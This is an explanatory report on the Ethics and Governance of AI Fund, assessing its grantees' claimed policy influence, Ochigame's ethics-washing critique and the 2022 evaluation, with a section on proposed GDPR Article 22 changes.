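On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission expects to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 of the GDPR away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi 2026).

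Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how this could work in practice. At present, if a company says it needs automation to carry out a contract, an equally effective human alternative can count against it. Under the proposal, that alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. Companies could also resist access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. This second change may matter more for explanations, because people obtain them through access requests.

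Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec tested the proposal on four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute. In one, four Uber drivers contested the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Under the amended law, the researchers argue, Uber could say that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. This is a reasoned warning from researchers at a trade union body about what a court might accept, not a forecast.

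The change to Article 22 may not be adopted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop it. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data but does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November 2026. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a text, the right to an explanation stands as the court described it.

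### Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

The American grantees also reported influencing governments abroad, and AI Now's claim about Canada is the strongest. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (April 2018), Dillon Reisman and colleagues at AI Now proposed that public agencies assess an automated decision system before using it. Agencies would tell the public about the system, invite comments, let outside researchers examine it, and give people a way to challenge its decisions.

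Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, put its Directive on Automated Decision-Making into effect on 1 April 2019. Officials must complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements for things such as expert review and human involvement.

The timing is consistent with AI Now having influenced Canada. AI Now published its framework a year before the directive took effect, and it told the fund that Canada had proposed to require these assessments while the Treasury Board was still developing its rules. However, in Etulain and colleagues' account, AI Now reported Canada's proposal without claiming to be its source, and they cite no Canadian document that credits AI Now. Governments had also long used similar assessments for privacy and the environment, and Canada left out the public comment stage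 that AI Now wanted. AI Now probably contributed to the concept and helped to popularise its name, while Canadian officials designed the tool. AI Now also discussed its framework with the Dutch government, with no reported result.

### The OECD principles and other international texts

Etulain and colleagues write that Berkman Klein's guidance to an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, led to AI principles that 42 countries adopted. They cite Berkman Klein's January 2019 report to the fund. The countries adopted the principles later, on 22 May 2019, so the report can show at most that Berkman Klein advised the experts during the drafting.

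The fund very likely contributed to the OECD's work on AI. The evaluators' list of works from the fund includes a public policy chapter from a 2019 OECD book, which suggests that someone with fund money helped write it. But the expert group on the OECD's AI principles had more than 50 members, and governments negotiated the final text.

Similarities between the OECD's principles and Berkman Klein's own ideas would not be strong evidence of influence either. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Berkman Klein compared 36 sets of AI principles in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found that they converged on eight themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness. Because so many groups were making similar recommendations, the OECD could have written much the same text without any one of them.

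The timing also casts doubt on Berkman Klein's claim about UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Berkman Klein reported in 2019 that its research on young people had informed UNICEF's guidance on AI for children, but UNICEF released the first draft only in September 2020. Its claim to have influenced Germany's AI strategy through an advisory role with the German government's Digital Council is more plausible. The council began work in August 2018, three months before the government adopted the strategy. It is unknown how much of Berkman Klein's advice the government took.

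### The Moral Machine and Germany's rules for driverless cars

The Media Lab's Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues found strong general preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

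A member of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving called the research important to the drafting of the commission's guidelines, according to a February 2020 Media Lab report that Etulain and colleagues cite. But the commission published them in June 2017, about three weeks before the fund announced its first round. The website was already running, so the commission may well have used the research, but the first-round grant cannot have paid for that work.

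The guidelines also depart from what most visitors to the site preferred, because they forbid cars to choose between potential victims by personal features such as age. If the Moral Machine influenced the commission, it may have done so by making such choices vivid enough that the commission decided to prohibit them.

### Data & Society's research and its British readers

Data & Society used its grant to study the people who make automated systems work. *AI in Context* (2019), by Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how new technology on family farms and in grocery shops with self-checkout machines moved work around and created more of it, often out of sight. Elish also wrote about "moral crumple zones", her term for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

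Etulain and colleagues report that the British government cited Data & Society in its February 2021 response to a House of Lords committee on AI, more than three years after the first round of grants. They do not say which work the government cited or on what point. The citation shows that officials knew of the research. It would show influence only if it supported a decision that the government might not otherwise have made, and the evaluators report no such decision.

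### From FAT ML to ACM FAccT

FAT ML started in 2014 as a workshop attached to a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers told Etulain and colleagues that the grant allowed them to turn the small annual workshop into a stand-alone conference, which first met in New York in February 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, took it on the following year, and it took its present name, ACM FAccT, around 2020.

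The conference was already sizeable by January 2019. Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability, and transparency* lists 41 peer-reviewed submissions, 13 tutorials and more than 80 scholarships for the Atlanta meeting, and the organisers expected over 500 participants. The fund paid for a conference in 2017 that has lasted, though the organisers might have found the money elsewhere, since several other workshops had fed into the conference and interest in the subject was rising quickly. The organisers had also planned an annotated bibliography of the field, but gave it up within a year because there was too much to read.

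The conference has since met in Barcelona, Seoul, Rio de Janeiro and Athens, and FAT/Asia, a meeting in Hong Kong, borrowed its vocabulary. Its studies of people have been less international. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), by Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues, examined 128 of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2022 that studied people whose country could be identified. In 84% of these papers all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States.

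## Criticism and evaluation of the fund, 2019 to 2022

The fund added 30 grantees between the first round and its close in 2022. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab received 62% of the $23.3 million it awarded in total. Their share of the first round was 78%, so if the fund paid that round as announced, they received about 55% of the money awarded afterwards.

### Later grants

Tim Hwang, whom the steering committee hired as director, had previously been Google's global public policy lead on AI, according to *Tim Hwang*, a profile from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The fund made 29 network grants totalling $8.1 million. The later ones included seed money for The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Another $400,000 went to research teams at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon working on fairness and explainability, according to the fund's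 news page, AI Initiative.

Five of the network grants, worth $1,295,685, went to other parts of Harvard, bringing the combined share of Harvard and MIT to 68%. Etulain and colleagues also list Hwang himself as a recipient, for a 2021 online conference on media manipulation. They do not say whether he was still director when the fund made the award, or who approved it. The amount is also uncertain, because they list $400,000 each for Hwang and the University of Texas at Austin, which would put the itemised grants about $340,000 above their stated total.

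The 2019 competition, on AI and the news, offered $750,000 and drew more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States. Two of the seven winners were foreign: Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Argentina, which investigated automated decisions in Latin America, and Tattle, which built tools for Indian fact-checkers working on WhatsApp. Together they received $175,000, or 23% of the money, compared with at most 11% for foreign recipients in the first round. Seven winners are too few to prove much, but the open call reached a group in South Asia, where the first round had no grantee.

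Hwang thanked 48 reviewers in The Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*. They included one each from Google, Microsoft, Apple and DeepMind, and one from the Seattle Times, which was among the winners. It is not known whether the Seattle Times reviewer judged the newspaper's application.

### Ito's resignation and the Media Lab's funding

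The Media Lab's annual grants stopped after 2018, a year before Berkman Klein's. The difference may be related to the scandal that broke at the lab in 2019, but the timing alone does not prove it.

According to Associated Press' *2 top researchers quitting MIT Media Lab over Epstein ties* (2019), Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the lab's Center for Civic Media, and J. Nathan Matias of CivilServant announced in August 2019 that they were leaving. They did so because the lab had taken money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein after he had served time for sex offences involving girls and young women. Zuckerman said that Joichi Ito, the lab's director, had failed to disclose both this funding and Epstein's investments in Ito's own venture capital fund.

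Ito resigned in September, after The New Yorker reported that the lab had tried to conceal the extent of its fundraising relationship with Epstein. He also left the board of the Knight Foundation (Associated Press, 2019). Knight was one of the fund's donors, so his seat there had been another overlap between donors and recipients. He left the MacArthur Foundation's board as well, and the foundation told NPR that the reported behaviour, if true, was not in keeping with its values (*M.I.T. Media Lab director steps down over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein*, 2019).

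There is no evidence that the resignation ended the lab's grants. Etulain and colleagues date the last one to 2018, before the scandal, and do not explain why there was no third, although they interviewed Ito in January 2022. Epstein was not among the fund's named donors.

### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student, worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and left in August 2019, right after Ito's first apology over Epstein. That December, Ochigame published the best-known attack on the fund, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), in The Intercept. It mainly argues that the talk of ethical AI, which Ito did much to promote, was "aligned strategically with a Silicon Valley effort" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions.

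The argument depends on which kinds of regulation companies will accept. Voluntary principles place little burden on them. Companies can also tolerate mild laws that require technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, and large firms may even prefer such laws because they can afford the specialists. Companies resist laws that restrict or ban a product. Ochigame gives the example of facial recognition, which four American cities banned in 2019 while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias. Research that treats injustice as a problem of biased data helps make the milder law look sufficient, whatever the researchers intend.

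Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded group that the Media Lab had joined. A California bill, S.B. 10, was to abolish cash bail and expand the use of software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether because of their research. They objected that the draft treated the software's flaws as technical and therefore fixable, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership.

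Ito privately shared some of their doubts, though the lab stayed in the Partnership. He wrote to the hedge fund manager David Siegel that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019, according to Ochigame, he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the Partnership, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions.

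Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The Partnership had published its finished report in April 2019, eight months before the article. Its staff recommended in Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) that policymakers either avoid using risk scores when deciding whether to jail people or find ways to meet ten requirements on matters such as bias and transparency. Ochigame mentions the requirements, and dismisses as "meek" a concession that many experts opposed detention based on a score alone, but omits the advice to avoid the tools. That advice is much closer to the students' position than the draft they described was.

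Still, the finished report does not refute the charge. It left courts a way to keep using the software, and, as Ochigame points out, none of the Partnership's major companies sold it, so they had little to lose. The Partnership on AI describes itself as independent of its members. A report on facial recognition, which several of them sold, would have been a harder test of that claim.

Some readers thought that Ochigame had ignored the many scholars and activists who were trying to expose harmful technology. But according to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin, both prominent critics of the industry, replied that they and others did not regard their work as "ethical AI". The collection grew out of a working group at Berkman Klein, so one of the fund's anchor institutions gave space to the criticism. Critics still make the charge, usually under the name "ethics-washing".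 *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, defines this as treating ethics as a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint.

### How well the charge fits the smaller grantees

Ochigame discusses three of the seven smaller recipients in the first round, focusing mostly on their ties with industry. A Microsoft researcher directed Data & Society, which had started with a Microsoft grant. Another Microsoft researcher co-founded AI Now, which had received money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the conference that grew out of FAT ML.

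Such ties are a reason for suspicion, but they don't determine what an organisation will argue. AI Now joined civil rights groups in telling California's court authorities that a risk score cannot show whether a particular person needs to be detained. Its position was therefore close to the students' on the reform that Ochigame uses as the main example. Ochigame also concedes that the field has produced "useful and nuanced" work, mainly by humanists and social scientists. Data & Society's studies of hidden labour probably fit that description.

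The charge fits FAT ML better, because much of the field's early work was on mathematical tests of fairness, which companies can adopt without giving up a product. The same is true of the Leverhulme Centre's research on interpretability, though the centre was studying what a binding law required. The charge fits Access Now worst, since the group lobbied for binding rules, used the Toronto Declaration to ask states to keep opaque systems out of high-risk uses, and eventually left the Partnership on AI. There is too little evidence to judge whether the charge fits Digital Asia Hub or ITS Rio. The Hub took money from Google, but the records of its events rarely show whether it preferred bans or voluntary rules.

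The fund later gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose campaign contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance, the sort of law that Ochigame says the industry opposes. On the other hand, people from both anchor institutions attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 to give him their views on content moderation before he testified to Congress. The fund's money also came largely from technology investors, though one of them, Omidyar, also funded The Intercept, according to a note in the article.

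### The 2022 evaluation

In August 2021, The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to assess what the fund had achieved. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, most of them proposals and reports by grantees. They sought 37 interviews and obtained 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and only two with outside organisations. They also surveyed 37 grantees, of whom eight replied.

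The evaluators found that 14 of the 39 grantees had given examples of informing public bodies or companies. That count is rough, because the evaluators' examples name 17 grantees and they do not say which three they left out. They also found that ten grantees had linked their work to specific changes in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which had received $1,367,188 between them, reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes.

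The research was plentiful but uneven. The evaluators listed 256 publications and other works and randomly sampled 45 academic pieces. About a third of the sample had at least 100 citations, and nearly a third had five or fewer.

The changes in national and local policy, all in North America, included the face surveillance bans, Canada's impact assessments and a New York City law that requires the police to publish their rules for each surveillance technology. The best-documented change was at Amazon, which added a bias test devised by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute to a product for its cloud customers and publicly credited their paper. The evaluators count this as a success, but Ochigame would probably see it as an example of the problem, since the test adjusts automated systems without restricting their use. The evaluation can't settle this disagreement because the evaluators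 measured whether grantees had influence, not whether that influence served the public.

The evaluators were blunter about geography, concluding that the fund "could have done more" when only 15% of grantees were based outside the United States. Their count of six leaves out the University of Regina in Canada. A broader count that also includes Access Now and all three British research centres comes to nine. But these nine received only about $1.9 million, or 8% of the money, so foreign organisations made up a much smaller share of the spending than of the grantees.

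### What the evaluation can support

The fund had no theory of change, a written account of how its activities were supposed to produce results, until the evaluators reconstructed one afterwards. Without targets set in advance, almost any influence could count as success. The evaluators acknowledge a version of this problem when discussing the AI ethics community that the anchors had hoped to build. Nobody had defined this community, so the evaluators could not say whether it had grown stronger, and their interviewees disagreed about whether it existed.

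Most of the evidence also came from grantees, who wrote many of the reports for the fund that was paying them and so had a reason to exaggerate their influence. Some influence probably went unreported, because technology companies seldom reveal whose advice they have taken and sometimes require confidentiality. It is unclear whether the grantees' overall influence was larger or smaller than reported.

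More fundamentally, the evaluators had nothing to compare the grantees with. They could establish that the ACLU hired a lawyer with the fund's money and that towns then passed bans, but not how many towns would have done so anyway. The 59 finalists who won nothing in the 2019 competition would have made a reasonable comparison group, but the first round has no such group because the organisers never invited applications.

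The headline numbers also give little information about the first round. Of the ten grantees that linked their work to specific changes, seven joined the fund later, among them the Massachusetts ACLU and the Oxford Internet Institute. The other three were Berkman Klein, the Media Lab and AI Now. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, the two anchors, received further annual grants, so not all of their results came from the 2017 grants. One that probably did is the change Massachusetts legislators made to their bill after a letter urging them to study pretrial risk scores more thoroughly. The anchors described the letter in their reports on the first year. CivilServant is a partial exception among the later grantees, because the Media Lab was already reporting its influence on the comment platform Disqus in February 2018.

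Etulain and colleagues advised funders of similar projects to survey the field before choosing grantees, and to consider quotas or caps by country and type of organisation. They also recommended defining the intended community and agreeing on a theory of change and a few measures at the start, with reviews every three or six months. Surveying the field might have made the most difference in 2017, when the fund relied on people it already knew, but it would also have slowed the fund, and the organisers prized speed.
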